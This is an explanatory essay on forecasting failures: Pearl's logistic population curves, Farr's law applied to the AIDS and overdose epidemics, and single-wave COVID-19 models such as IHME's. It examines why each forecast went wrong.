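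Immigration also isn't enough to explain the failure. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) points out that the United States outgrew the curve as an open system, which people can enter from outside. Yet Pearl's forecasts for the whole world, which has no immigration, failed by an even wider margin. According to Nautilus, he once put the world's limit at 2 billion people, a number the population had passed by 1930. Time's *Flattened Population* describes a later curve that would level off at 2.6 billion after another 160 years or so, but the world now has more than three times that many people.

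Joel Cohen, who collected dozens of estimates of the limit on population in 1995, attributed their failure to a shared assumption that the limit was constant. A growing population can raise the limit by clearing land, building irrigation canals and inventing machines, or lower it by, for instance, cutting down forests. A fixed land area therefore does not imply a fixed limit on population, even if some limit exists.

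### Could any census have refuted the law?

Pearl and colleagues restated their main condition in 1940. A population would keep to its curve only if there had been "no serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of its growth, whether climatic, geological, biological, economic or social. That list covers almost everything that affects births, deaths and migration.

The larger problem is that Pearl and colleagues judged whether the condition held by how close the census counts were to the curve. Between 1910 and 1930 the United States fought in a world war, went through the influenza epidemic of 1918 and shut out most European immigrants. They nevertheless saw no evidence of a substantial alteration, because the counts of 1920 and 1930 were close to the curve. They did not discuss whether the Depression was a serious economic alteration, only whether the 1940 count was far enough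 from the curve to indicate one.

Used this way, the caveat means that no count can refute the law, because any count far from the curve is taken as evidence that conditions have changed. Pearl and Reed also suggested that a population might switch to a new logistic curve, with a higher ceiling, well before it reached the old ceiling. A country could then grow indefinitely through a series of these curves without levelling off, so even passing the original ceiling would not count against the theory.

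No census could refute the general law, but anyone can check the dated forecasts that Pearl and colleagues published for every second decade up to 2100. Pearl and colleagues also kept their promise to refit the curve.

Baker also made his forecast conditional, but he specified that it depended on no reversal in the birth rate and no change in the immigration laws. Both conditions can be checked without looking at the population total, so a reader in 1947 could have seen from the birth figures alone that his forecast no longer applied. This check would have given early warning, though it would not have made his predicted peak of 160 million any more accurate.

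### What critics said at the time

Pearl became more ambitious after 1920. *Pearl's Prophetic Curve*, a paper given at a history of science meeting in July 2026, describes how he presented the logistic as a biological law for populations of every kind and promoted it to planners as a forecasting tool. The paper argues that this depended on treating a population as if it were a single organism.

The economist A. B. Wolfe (1927) attacked this analogy in *Is There a Biological Law of Human Population Growth?* He distinguished between using the logistic formula to fill gaps between censuses and using it to predict future growth. He examined Pearl's assumptions and the effects of culture on population, and concluded that the formula's value was doubtful.

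The 1920 forecast also lacked a margin of error, a weakness that statisticians took up. Pearl and colleagues' table gives the population of 2100 on the 1920 curve as 196.681 million, to the nearest thousand people. Harold Hotelling's 1927 article on population estimates dealt with differential equations subject to error, and in 1930 Henry Schultz wrote about the standard error of a forecast from a curve, which is the typical size of the error that random variation in the data would cause.

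Such a margin would have been an improvement, but it is calculated as if the formula were correct, so it would not have allowed for the baby boom. Pflaumer's results show how misleading such a margin can be. A logistic curve fitted to all the censuses from 1790 to 2010 has a ceiling of 485 million, with a standard error of about 35 million. That ceiling is 300 million higher than the one from the 1940 fit, a difference of more than eight times the standard error.

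Pearl's reputation suffered for other reasons too. He also studied ageing and disease, and Kingsland (1984) recounts in *Raymond Pearl* how his rival Edwin Bidwell Wilson seized on his mistakes and blocked his appointment at Harvard in 1929. The 1930 census came within 0.3 percent of the curve's forecast.

### The parabola that came closer

One of the best long-range forecasts of the American population had no theory behind it. James Stevens, a professor of physics at the University of Maine, fitted a parabola to the censuses of 1790 to 1880 and published his results in 1900 and 1910. His formula was

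P(t) = a + b·t + c·t²

where P is the population, t is time and a, b and c are constants chosen to match the data. It has no ceiling and says nothing about land, births or immigration. Stevens forecast 287.8 million people for 2000, and the census counted 281.4 million. He was 2.3 percent too high after 120 years, while Pearl and Reed, with three more censuses, were 34 percent too low.

The accuracy of Stevens's parabola depended a good deal on how he chose his constants, so it does not by itself show that the parabola was the better method. An ordinary least-squares parabola through the same ten censuses gives about 257 million for 2000, which is 9 percent too low. That is still much closer than the logistic forecast, but not remarkably accurate.

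The astronomer Henry Pritchett, later president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did worse with a very similar formula. He also used the censuses up to 1880 but added a term in t³, and his forecasts were reasonable for a few decades and then ran too high. Edward Wigglesworth, a clergyman and Harvard professor, assumed in 1775 that the population would keep doubling every 25 years. That gives 640 million for 1975, when the actual population was below 220 million. So many people published forecasts for so many dates that someone was likely to come close to the census of 2000, and nobody in 1910 could have known that it would be Stevens.

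His parabola also gives 3.4 billion Americans in 2500 and 10.1 billion in 3000, and he had no better grounds for those figures. It could not have accounted for the Depression, the baby boom or the changes in immigration law. Their combined effect happened to leave the population of 2000 near his curve.

There is some reason to prefer curves like his. A parabola's percentage growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero at a finite population, and Pflaumer finds that this matches the American record better than the logistic does. But he made that comparison with two centuries of data already available. To judge the formulas more fairly, he refitted each one to data ending at successive censuses from 1890 onwards and compared its forecasts with the later counts. The formulas differed greatly in accuracy, and some simple ones did better than more complex ones. Repeated forecasts are much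 better evidence about a method than a single success, although these all come from one country's history.

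## How an assumed symmetry misjudged the AIDS epidemic in 1990

Pearl and Reed assumed that growth would level off at a ceiling. A forecaster who fits a bell curve also assumes that the rate will fall after its peak as fast as it rose. Bregman and Langmuir made this assumption about AIDS in 1990, taking it from William Farr, an English physician and statistician who had studied a smallpox epidemic 150 years earlier.

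### Farr's law

Smallpox killed more than 30,000 people in England and Wales between 1837 and 1839. Farr, who worked at the General Register Office, compared the deaths in successive quarters. Martin reports in *The Epidemic Curve of Smallpox* that deaths rose by about 30 percent a quarter at first, then by 6 percent, and then fell. Farr could not explain why, but he found a numerical pattern in the decline. The table shows his figures for London. The two right-hand columns show the ratio of each number in his calculated series to the one before, and then the ratio of each of those ratios to the one before it.

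| Quarter | Average deaths | Farr's series | Ratio | Second ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,103 | 1,103 | | |
| 2 | 959 | 967 | 0.877 | |
| 3 | 611 | 611 | 0.632 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 240 | 278 | 0.455 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 91 | 91 | 0.327 | 0.72 |

In later epidemiologists' version of Farr's law, the second ratio stays constant throughout an epidemic. Farr called the agreement between his series and the deaths remarkable. But Martin found that Farr had probably chosen his constants to match the first, third and fifth figures exactly, so only the other two test the pattern.

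A constant second ratio below 1 always produces a bell curve. Suppose an epidemic starts with 100 cases, the first ratio is 4 and the second ratio is ½. The ratios are then 4, 2, 1, ½ and ¼, and the counts are 100, 400, 800, 800, 400 and 100. In general, if r is the first ratio and q the second ratio, the count after t steps is

I(t) = I(0) · rᵗ · q^(t(t−1)/2)

The exponent of q contains t², so the q term eventually outweighs rᵗ and the counts fall. The logarithm of I(t) is a parabola that opens downward, so I(t) is a normal curve. Farr never published an equation. The epidemiologist John Brownlee worked out most of the mathematics after Farr's death, according to *Relatedness of the Incidence Decay with Exponential Adjustment (IDEA) Model* (Santillana, Tuite and colleagues, 2016).

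Anyone who accepts Farr's law can calculate the second half of an epidemic from the first. But in 1840 Farr himself fitted his series only to the decline, and he noted that the decline was slower than the rise.

In 1866, Farr correctly predicted that an outbreak of cattle plague would end within months. A member of Parliament had warned that the disease might kill nearly all the country's cattle, but Farr observed that cases, though still rising, were rising by a smaller ratio in each four-week period. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* calls this probably the first mathematical forecast of an epidemic. In 1873, another writer tried to extend the method to cholera and scarlet fever, without success.

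Smallpox itself often departed from the symmetric pattern. Martin examined deaths in 12 London smallpox epidemics between 1716 and 1902. Five fit symmetric curves, four fit lopsided curves, and three were too irregular to fit any single-peaked curve.

### Six yearly counts

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, damages the immune system over years. In AIDS, the late stage of the infection, patients develop illnesses that a healthy immune system would prevent. Bregman and Langmuir had yearly counts of new American AIDS cases, which rose from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987, but the yearly percentage increase shrank over time.

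*Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) reports that the AIDS projection used a second ratio of 0.8647, meaning that each year's growth ratio was 0.8647 times the previous year's. The projection for 1988 was 21,978 cases, 1.137 times the 1987 count. The next ratio was therefore 0.983, which gave 21,604 cases in 1989, and the one after that was 0.850, which gave 18,363 in 1990. The projected epidemic peaked in late 1988 and fell to about 920 cases in 1995, the same as in 1982.

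Six counts yield only four second ratios, and the whole forecast depended on a single constant that Bregman and Langmuir took from them. With their constant of 0.8647, the yearly figures add up to about 145,000 cases. The published total of about 200,000 presumably allowed for cases missing from the series. With a constant of 0.95 and the same 1987 count and growth rate, the epidemic would have peaked in 1992 and reached about 380,000 cases.

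The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the paper with two critical editorials. Mitchell Gail and Ron Brookmeyer, who had developed a rival forecasting method, wrote one, and researchers at the CDC wrote the other. According to a news agency report in *The Globe and Mail*, the journal's editor said that three "world-class" reviewers had urged publication and that the historical approach might be right.

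Langmuir, a former chief epidemiologist at the CDC, thought public health leaders were exaggerating. In January 1990 he called a prediction of 100,000 more cases within 18 months "inflammatory", according to the archive's summary of *Letter from Alexander D. Langmuir to David E. Rogers*. The prediction was too high, since later counts imply at most about 85,000 cases, but his own curve gives only about 25,000 for the same period.

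### What the case reports showed

CDC received 32,196 reports of new cases in 1988 and 35,238 in 1989. The projections were 32 percent too low for 1988 and 39 percent too low for 1989. By the end of January 1990, about six weeks before the paper appeared, CDC had received 121,645 reports in total. The projected total for the end of 1989 was only about 97,000.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the forecast's error. Doctors often report a case months after diagnosing it, so each year's reports include some diagnoses from earlier years. In 1987 CDC also widened its definition of AIDS, adding conditions such as severe wasting and HIV-related brain disease. CDC's *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* estimates that about 15 percent of recent cases did not meet the old definition. Subtracting 15 percent from the reported cases leaves about 27,000 in 1988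 and 30,000 in 1989, which is still well above the projections and rising.

Late reports can also distort the forecast itself by making the most recent counts too low, so growth seems to be slowing more than it is.

The later figures also need caution, because in 1993 CDC widened the definition again to include people with HIV who had very low counts of a certain immune cell, even if they were not yet ill. The peak of 75,457 diagnoses in 1992 and the total of 774,467 by the end of 2000 both include such people, so they exaggerate the forecast's error. But the forecast had failed before that change. Rothenberg (1993), in *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, gives 230,941 reported cases through 1991, so in less than two years the epidemic had passed the size Bregman and Langmuir expected it ever to reach.

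### Long incubation and overlapping epidemics

AIDS usually develops many years after infection, and CDC's analysts used a median delay of about ten years. A group of 100,000 people who all catch HIV in the same year shows how this delay affects Farr's law. With the slightly shorter incubation times that Nishiura quotes from a Japanese forecast, about 19,000 of them would develop AIDS within five years, another 45,000 in the next five, and 29,000 in the five after that.

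Yearly cases in this group nearly quadruple from the first year to the second, but grow by only 18 percent from the fifth to the sixth. Growth slows although nobody has changed their behaviour and the virus has not run out of people to infect. A forecaster who applied Farr's law to the first six yearly counts, using the average second ratio, would conclude that cases had just peaked and that the total would be about 43,500. But cases peak in the eighth year and the total is 100,000. The forecast is wrong because the early counts include only the people who fell ill unusually fast.

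According to Nishiura, Bregman and Langmuir's critics cited a survey from the late 1980s that put the number of people with HIV at five times the total number of AIDS cases in the forecast, or about a million. Unless treatment could prevent most of them from ever developing AIDS, the forecast total of 200,000 was far too low.

The national figures also combined several epidemics. HIV spread at different times among gay men, people who injected drugs, recipients of blood products and heterosexual couples. Suppose that an identical epidemic begins in another group three years after the one in the earlier example, which had counts of 100, 400, 800, 800, 400 and 100. The combined counts are 100, 400, 800, 900, 800, 900, 800, 400 and 100. The first three are the same as before, so a forecaster could not tell from them that a second group will double the total.

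A review of Farr's report noted that the smallpox epidemic he studied was also a succession of smaller epidemics. Martin found that outbreaks within London began at about the same time in every district but then ran different courses. In 1871, smallpox deaths peaked in February in the east of the city and in June in the north.

Even a single epidemic need not be symmetric. Santillana and colleagues found that Farr's law holds only if the number of people each infected person infects falls by a constant percentage with each round of transmission, and the epidemic stays small compared with the population. Better infection control or growing caution could have this effect for a while, but there is no reason to expect either to do so at a constant rate. Farr expected it because he believed that infection lost some of its force in every body it passed through, an idea that modern biology does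 not support.

The conditions also apply to new infections, but Bregman and Langmuir counted people who had caught HIV years earlier. Nishiura mainly objects that they did not explain why the curve should be symmetric. Early COVID-19 forecasts relied on the same assumption, according to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*.

Santillana and colleagues still found the method useful for short-term projections. When they applied it to Ebola and chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, the second ratio varied greatly from one period to the next, but its geometric mean gave reasonable results. In October 2014 the chikungunya ratio jumped far above 1 as a new wave apparently began, and they suggest that such jumps might serve as a warning.

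### Estimating past infections from cases

Gail and Brookmeyer's method is called back-calculation. It uses the delay between infection and illness to estimate how many people have already caught the virus. Rothenberg gives the equation as

A(t) = ∫ I(x) · H(t − x) dx

A(t) is the number of AIDS cases at time t, H(t − x) is the number of people who caught HIV x years earlier, and I(x) is the share of them who develop AIDS after x years. Analysts know A from case reports and estimate I from studies of patients. They then look for the history of infections, H, that best fits the cases, and run the equation forward to forecast new ones. This works well for the next few years because most people who will develop AIDS in that time already have the virus.

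Recent infections are much harder to estimate. With the incubation times used above, only about 2.5 percent of people develop AIDS within two years of infection, so very different numbers of recent infections fit the case reports almost equally well. For its 1990 projections, CDC considered a range of zero to 150,000 new infections a year since mid-1987. One analyst's calculation implied only about 10,000 infections from 1986 through 1988. CDC replaced his figures with higher ones because blood tests of military personnel suggested many more infections.

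Drugs that delay AIDS also distort back-calculation, because cases fall for a time even if infections do not, which makes the estimate of infections too low. To correct for this, Brookmeyer and Gail assumed that treatment from mid-1987 cut the risk of progressing to AIDS by 65 percent.

Including an incubation period in a forecast does not make up for poor estimates of infections. Japanese forecasters included one, but they assumed that infections would rise in a straight line and used an unsound ratio to estimate the number of undiagnosed infections. Nishiura found that they predicted too many AIDS cases for all three main routes of transmission.

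In the United States, back-calculation was not clearly more accurate than extrapolation. Rothenberg compares forecasts of total cases through 1991. Two made by back-calculation ranged from 84,000 to 295,000, and five made by extrapolating curves ranged from 185,000 to 324,000. The reported total was 230,941, or 272,510 with an allowance for unreported cases. Bregman and Langmuir's curve gives about 130,000.

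Extrapolations depended heavily on the choice of formula. Rothenberg used data up to 1984 to project AIDS cases through the end of 1992. A straight line gave 11,068 cases and an exponential curve gave 9.3 million, while the provisional count was 284,840. The more successful forecasters used formulas between these extremes and projected only a few years ahead.

In 1986 the Public Health Service projected 270,000 AIDS cases by the end of 1991, 17 percent more than the reported total. The error is larger under the definition of AIDS used in 1986, because the reported total includes cases that only the 1987 definition covers. But the projection almost equals the total adjusted for unreported cases.

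Bregman and Langmuir were right that the epidemic was slowing. *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.* (1992) found that both back-calculation and extrapolation had tended to predict too many cases, often by a wide margin. It attributed the overestimates mainly to a large drop in new infections among gay men that began between 1983 and 1985, and found no evidence that treatment caused them. But cases kept rising for years after infections fell, because so many people already had the virus.

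### The overdose forecast of 2014

Darakjy, Brady and colleagues (2014), in *Applying Farr's Law to project the drug overdose mortality epidemic*, used Bregman and Langmuir's method to forecast overdose deaths in the United States. They reasoned that drug use can spread through social networks somewhat as a disease does, and that deaths and opioid prescriptions had both begun to level off around 2007. From 32 yearly counts, ending with 41,340 deaths in 2011, they projected that annual deaths would peak at about 50,000 in 2016 and 2017 and fall to about 6,000 by 2035. Their university announced the result under the headline *Drug Overdose Epidemic to Recede Soon*.

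The forecast depended on a second ratio of 0.9876, the average of the five yearly values from 2007 to 2011: 0.906, 0.968, 1.003, 1.020 and 1.041. The values rose every year, and the last three were above 1, which means growth was speeding up. Without 2007, the average is 1.008, and the same method predicts that deaths will grow by a larger percentage each year and never peak.

The projection was accurate at first, giving 48,127 overdose deaths for 2014, when CDC counted 47,055, according to infoDOCKET's *New Data From CDC* (2016). Then deaths rose sharply. *Changing dynamics of the drug overdose epidemic in the United States*, by Jalal, Buchanich and colleagues, uses data up to 2016 and puts them at 174 a day, or about 63,500 a year. Extending the average growth since 1980, 6.4 percent a year, would have given about 56,000 for 2016, still too low but closer than the 50,038 that Darakjy and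 colleagues projected.

The main reason was a change in the drugs people were taking. Darakjy and colleagues had warned that people might switch to heroin if prescription opioids became harder to get, but their curve did not allow for it. *Modeling and forecasting age-specific drug overdose mortality in the United States* (Böttcher, Chou and D'Orsogna, 2023) attributes the surge since 2013 mainly to methamphetamine and fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. Unintentional fentanyl overdoses killed 2,139 people in 2012 and 70,813 in 2022, according to *The American fentanyl epidemic* (Wickizer, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). The 2014 projection for 2022 was 41,686 deaths from all drugs combined. Overdose deaths eventually fell to about 80,000 in 2024, still more than twice the projection for that year.

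## How single-wave curves failed for COVID-19 in 2020

When COVID-19 reached Europe and the United States in early 2020, forecasters had records of complete outbreaks of the same disease, which Bregman and Langmuir had lacked. By 1 March, the Chinese provinces outside Hubei, where the epidemic began, were together reporting fewer than 10 new cases a day. Their case totals had risen and levelled off along an S-shaped curve in little more than a month. Forecasters elsewhere then fitted single-wave curves to epidemics that had barely started.

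### Completed outbreaks in China

Wu, Darcet and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak*, studied 29 provinces outside Hubei. They used the ordinary logistic curve and a more flexible version:

y′ = r·yᵖ·(1 − (y/L)^α)

The first part, r·yᵖ, is Viboud and colleagues' formula for early growth, and the bracket adds a ceiling L. A larger α makes growth stop more abruptly near that ceiling. When p and α both equal 1, the whole formula is the logistic equation.

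The flexible curve closely matched the completed outbreaks. But when Wu and colleagues fitted it only to data from before the inflection point, its forecasts varied very widely, and many were far above the number of cases China went on to have. Early logistic fits usually underestimate the final number of cases, but these forecasts were too high because the government changed the conditions, locking down Wuhan on 23 January, with most provinces declaring a top-level emergency within two days. The forecasts became accurate only when the data extended past the peak.

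The good fits therefore came from places that ended their outbreaks with strict measures and kept those measures in force throughout. In Western Europe, by contrast, the estimated α was small, meaning that cases fell slowly after the peak. Wu and colleagues suggest that most European governments locked down only after the virus was spreading locally.

### Fitting epidemics in progress

In *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, Alberti and Faranda (2020) fitted logistic curves to different stretches of the Chinese and Italian epidemics. They allowed for an error of 30 percent in either direction in the last count to see how much each forecast depended on it. The range of forecasts was very wide with one week of data and narrowed only as the epidemic matured. For China, only the fits that used data up to 21 February passed a statistical test of agreement with the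 observed totals.

Even fits to the first 30 days of data from the Italian regions of Lombardy, Marche and Puglia predicted the following days poorly. In Puglia, where the virus arrived later, Alberti and Faranda could not fit a logistic curve to the first two weeks because exponential growth had not yet begun. They point out that restrictions change how fast the virus spreads, so an epidemic under successive restrictions is a mixture of several logistic curves.

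Some forecasters applied the Chinese pattern directly to other countries. In *Outbreak Trends of Coronavirus Disease–2019 in India*, Tiwari, Kumar and Guleria (2020) used machine learning and data up to 3 April to predict that India's outbreak would peak in the second half of April and be under control around the end of May. They expected around 68,978 confirmed cases. Wu and colleagues reported that India had 952 confirmed cases per million people by 24 July, or about 1.3 million in total, and the number was still growing exponentially.

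### The IHME bell curve

The most influential single-wave forecast in the United States came from IHME, which released its first state-by-state projections on 26 March. White House officials were citing them within days.

Most epidemiologists used transmission models, which calculate how people move from susceptible to infected and then to recovered or dead. In *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the IHME team objected that these models generally assumed random mixing and implied millions of deaths unless governments acted, and that few had predicted a peak and decline. Strict distancing had already produced a peak in Wuhan. The team therefore fitted a curve to deaths, which it considered more reliable than case counts because testing rates differed so much between countries.

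The curve for total deaths per head can be written as

D(t) = (L/2)·(1 + erf(s(t − T)))

where erf, the error function, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. L is the ceiling, T is the date of the peak in daily deaths, and s sets how fast the wave rises and falls. The slope of this curve, which gives the daily deaths, is

(L·s/√π)·exp(−s²(t − T)²)

This is a normal bell curve, the shape Farr's law also produces. Because it is symmetric, a forecaster who thinks daily deaths have peaked can estimate the final toll by doubling the deaths so far.

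A few weeks of rising deaths in a state provide little information about T or L, so the modellers took the timing from places where the epidemic was further along. For each place, they counted the days between reaching a threshold of 0.31 deaths per million and imposing distancing measures. They then estimated how this delay affected the date of the peak, using 13 places where daily deaths had peaked by 14 April: Wuhan, six Italian regions, four Spanish regions and two counties near Seattle. They used the estimated relationship as the starting assumption for every other state and country, and local data could adjust it.

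The modellers chose those places because deaths there had already peaked. This excluded any region whose measures had been too weak to bring about a peak, so the sample was bound to make distancing look effective. In *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) objected to the assumption that distancing policies work equally well everywhere, because American measures were looser than Wuhan's and differed between states.

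Aravkin, one of IHME's modellers, writes that as data came in, many peaks turned out to be lopsided or wider than the bell curve. For places with at least 18 days of data, IHME therefore combined 13 bell curves, spaced two days apart around the estimated peak. The combination could be lopsided or flatter than a single bell curve. But its component peaks all lay within 12 days of the estimated one, so it could not represent a new wave in the summer.

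IHME's central forecast of US COVID-19 deaths rose and fell during April. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* gives the forecast's range for 26 March and its very wide range for 13 April. On 17 April, the central forecast fell to 60,308. Reuters' *U.S. coronavirus deaths projected at over 74,000 by August* (2020) reported that it was back up to 74,073 by 27 April. The forecast nearly doubled on 4 May, when IHME (2020) changed its model. By 4 August, 156,668 people had died, according to the Johns Hopkins University count in Medical Xpress' *US adds 1,300 virus deaths in 24 hours* (2020).

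| Date of forecast | US deaths by about the start of August | 95 percent range | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 | KQED |
| 13 April | 68,841 | 30,188–175,965 | IHME; KQED |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 | IHME |
| 27 April | 74,073 | | Reuters |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 | IHME |

The toll was 2.6 times the central forecast of 17 April and about 16,000 above the top of its range, though it fell within the ranges of 26 March and 13 April. Between 13 and 17 April, IHME lowered its central forecast and narrowed the range, partly because mobile phone data showed that people in some states had reduced their movements earlier than expected.

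The new model of 4 May combined the bell curve with a transmission model, so it could represent a resurgence if people began to meet more often. In IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020), Emmanuela Gakidou, one of the lead modellers, said projected deaths had increased mainly because states were no longer maintaining the strict distancing that the earlier model had assumed. IHME also acknowledged that peaks in various countries were flatter and longer than expected.

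IHME used the combined model only until 26 May, according to *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the next model replaced the bell curve with splines, which are flexible curves made of short joined pieces. The forecasts were still too low for a while, but by much less. The 27 June forecast was more than 4 percent below the actual toll at the end of July, according to *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*.

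### Errors in next-day forecasts

IHME's first model also did badly when predicting just one day ahead. *Learning as We Go*, an evaluation by Marchant and colleagues, found that actual deaths fell outside the model's next-day 95 percent interval in 73 percent of states on 30 March, 67 percent on 31 March, 76 percent on 1 April and 51 percent on 2 April, far above the expected 5 percent.

The errors went in both directions. On 30 March, deaths were below the interval in 47 percent of states and above it in 26 percent. A day later, they were below it in 16 percent and above it in 51 percent. Newer forecasts did no better than older ones. For 1 April, the intervals published three days earlier contained the count in 43 percent of states, and those published the day before contained it in only 24 percent.

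In April far more outcomes fell within the intervals. For next-day forecasts, the share was between 74 and 100 percent of states. Marchant and colleagues attribute this to wider intervals, since the central forecasts were no more accurate than before. According to Aravkin, IHME at first calculated the intervals from the fit itself, which assumes the formula is correct, but from 5 April it based them on the errors in the model's earlier forecasts. This is a better method, but those errors came from a period when most restrictions were still in place, so they contained little information about what would happen once states lifted the restrictions.

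Some of these misses reflect how officials reported deaths. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, compared five sources of daily death counts for New York State and found large differences. One showed a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of a correction to earlier figures. Even a perfect forecast of the deaths on each day would have missed some of the reported counts.

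The reporting problems only partly excuse the forecasts' errors, because a prediction interval for reported deaths should allow for such problems. Chin and colleagues examined four models of deaths in New York and found that only 10.2 percent of predictions came within 10 percent of the death count in the data source used to train the model. The model with the most reliable intervals, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, appeared only in mid-April, after the state had made its main decisions.

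IHME's forecasts of intensive-care beds in New York were first too high and then too low. Those made between 25 and 31 March overestimated the number of beds in use on 1 April, and even uncertainty intervals 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide did not contain the actual figure. In late April, the model predicted that no beds would be in use by mid-May.

Chin and colleagues link overestimates like these to a serious mistake, a state directive of 25 March that sent more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes because officials expected hospitals to run out of beds. Over 5,800 people died in nursing homes. IHME published its projections the day after the directive, so they are unlikely to have prompted it, but the case shows how much harm an overestimate can do.

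### Opposite futures for Spain

A single-wave curve always levels off, whatever data it is fitted to. Castro and colleagues fitted their lockdown model, which allows for continued growth, to Spanish cases up to 29 March, 18 days after the authorities closed schools and universities. The fit was good, but the 95 percent range of predictions included both an epidemic that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. The lockdown produced a peak in only 26 percent of the fitted versions. Cases did peak, on about 18 April, but by then the government had closed all non-essential businesses, which Castro and colleagues think may have been important.

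Small differences in how well people kept to the lockdown could decide between the two futures. In the model, cases eventually fall only if

R₀ × (share of people outside confinement) < 1

where R₀ is again the number of people each infected person infects at the start. With the constants inferred for Spain, it is about 20. (This is very high, probably because patients stayed on the official list of active cases for weeks.) Each day 6.2 percent of the people outside confinement enter it and 0.7 percent of those inside leave. In the long run about 10 percent of people are outside, so each infected person infects about two others and cases keep growing.

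If only 0.3 percent of confined people left confinement each day, the share outside would settle below 5 percent and cases would peak. By the model's formula, the case counts in this epidemic and the one that keeps growing differ by only 6 percent after 18 days, a gap that errors in testing and reporting could easily hide. After 90 days, the count in the growing epidemic is four times as high and still rising, while the count in the other has just stopped growing.

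Castro and colleagues found that adding more days of data did not always narrow the range of predictions, even when they used error-free simulated data. With data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the date on which Spain would have fewer than 1,000 active cases was still uncertain by about three months. Castro and colleagues recommend publishing probabilities, as weather forecasters do.

### A test in 251 regions

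The best evidence for S-shaped curves comes from a test on 251 countries and regions. Kriston (2020), in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, fitted a logistic model to their data up to 29 March and later compared its forecasts with the case counts. Half the regions had at most 25 days of data, and half had at most 139 cases.

The model was hierarchical, meaning it estimated all the curves together and treated their constants as similar but not identical. A region with only a few days of data therefore got a curve close to the average of the others.

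| Horizon | Agreement between forecasts and counts (1 is perfect) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.94 | 108 percent |
| One month | 0.83 | 213 percent |
| Two months | 0.68 | 425 percent |

The two measures give different impressions because Kriston calculated the agreement on a logarithmic scale. Some regions had a handful of cases and others had more than 100,000, so being wrong by a factor of two matters little on that scale. A few enormous overestimates can also dominate an average percentage error. The median error was much lower than the average, below 20 percent at every horizon, with overestimates and underestimates partly cancelling out.

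After two months, though, the forecast was less than a third of the actual number in 29 percent of regions and at least three times the actual number in another 20 percent. The worst underestimates were in places where the epidemic had hardly begun in March. Among regions that went on to have at least 10,000 cases, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 440 in Bangladesh, 110 in Belarus and 48 in India. In Austria, it was four times too high. Kriston attributes these errors to the assumption that control measures were similar everywhere, since Austria had suppressed its first wave unusually well, while growth in India and Bangladesh had hardly slowed.

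The method worked reasonably well over two weeks, and for longer in places that followed the average course. In July, Wu and colleagues similarly found that their seven-day forecasts were accurate in countries where the outbreak was well past its peak but too low in India, Argentina and Israel. They recommended treating the ceiling of a logistic curve as a lower bound on the final number of cases. *Measuring the worldwide spread of COVID-19 using a comprehensive modeling method* also found that logistic curves generally gave lower estimates of epidemic size than a transmission model did.

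### How behaviour bends the curve back up

An epidemic can slow down because the virus is running out of people to infect or because people are meeting less. Immunity keeps cases down for as long as it lasts, but distancing does so only while people keep it up. Forecasters cannot tell from case counts alone which of the two is slowing the epidemic.

Immunity could hardly have caused the slowdown in COVID-19 cases in the spring of 2020. The United States had 650,000 confirmed cases on 16 April, about 0.2 percent of its population. Even if ten times as many people had caught the virus, 98 percent had not. There was therefore no reason to expect the slowdown to outlast the restrictions.

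Several forecasts of a single wave looked excellent at that point. KQED reported that an MIT model had predicted a plateau at about 600,000 American cases. Another model, from applied mathematicians at the University of Washington, predicted a total of about 1 million cases and almost no new ones by early June if distancing policies stayed in place. By 4 August the country had 4.77 million confirmed cases and was adding more than 50,000 a day. The MIT model was a transmission model, so modelling how a disease spreads does not by itself prevent this mistake.

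States began to reopen in May, and the epidemic moved from New York to states such as Arizona, Florida and California. Wu and colleagues note that their single-wave formula cannot, "by construction", represent a second wave. For European countries and others whose first wave had ended, they left out all data after 5 June. In July they stopped publishing forecasts, because epidemics had entered second waves that depended on the circumstances of each country.

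Forecasts can also affect the behaviour they predict. A self-defeating forecast leads people to act in a way that makes it false. If a projection of millions of deaths persuades a government to close schools and businesses, far fewer people may die, and the projection will look absurd. A low forecast can fail in the opposite way, by encouraging people to relax too soon. On 17 April, IHME said that some states might be able to ease restrictions from 4 May if they had strong containment measures, and warned that easing too early could cause a resurgence. The epidemiologist Ruth Etzioni told the health news site STAT that she worried about complacency, because people would credit the fall in projected deaths to the government's response even though the earlier projections had been shaky.

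It is hard to say how much forecasts changed the course of COVID-19 in 2020. Nobody can observe the same epidemic without the forecasts, and governments were also responding to many other things, including full hospitals and the news from Italy. A difference between a forecast and the outcome is therefore weak evidence that the forecast changed the outcome.

### Forecast or conditional projection?

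In *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, the philosopher Schroeder (2021) defends IHME's early April model by distinguishing a forecast, which predicts what will happen, from a conditional projection, which predicts what would happen under a stated assumption. For example, "The hurricane will weaken if it makes landfall" is not wrong if the hurricane stays at sea. On this reading, the model projected about 60,000 deaths if the United States imposed strict distancing everywhere and kept it up through May. The country never did, so the actual death toll can't prove the projection wrong.

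IHME's own wording supports this reading. The heading on its website was "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and IHME warned in its first paper that its results would not hold without vigorous enforcement in all states. Schroeder also argues that the number was reasonable as a best case, since Germany, with about a quarter of the American population, had about 9,000 deaths in its first wave.

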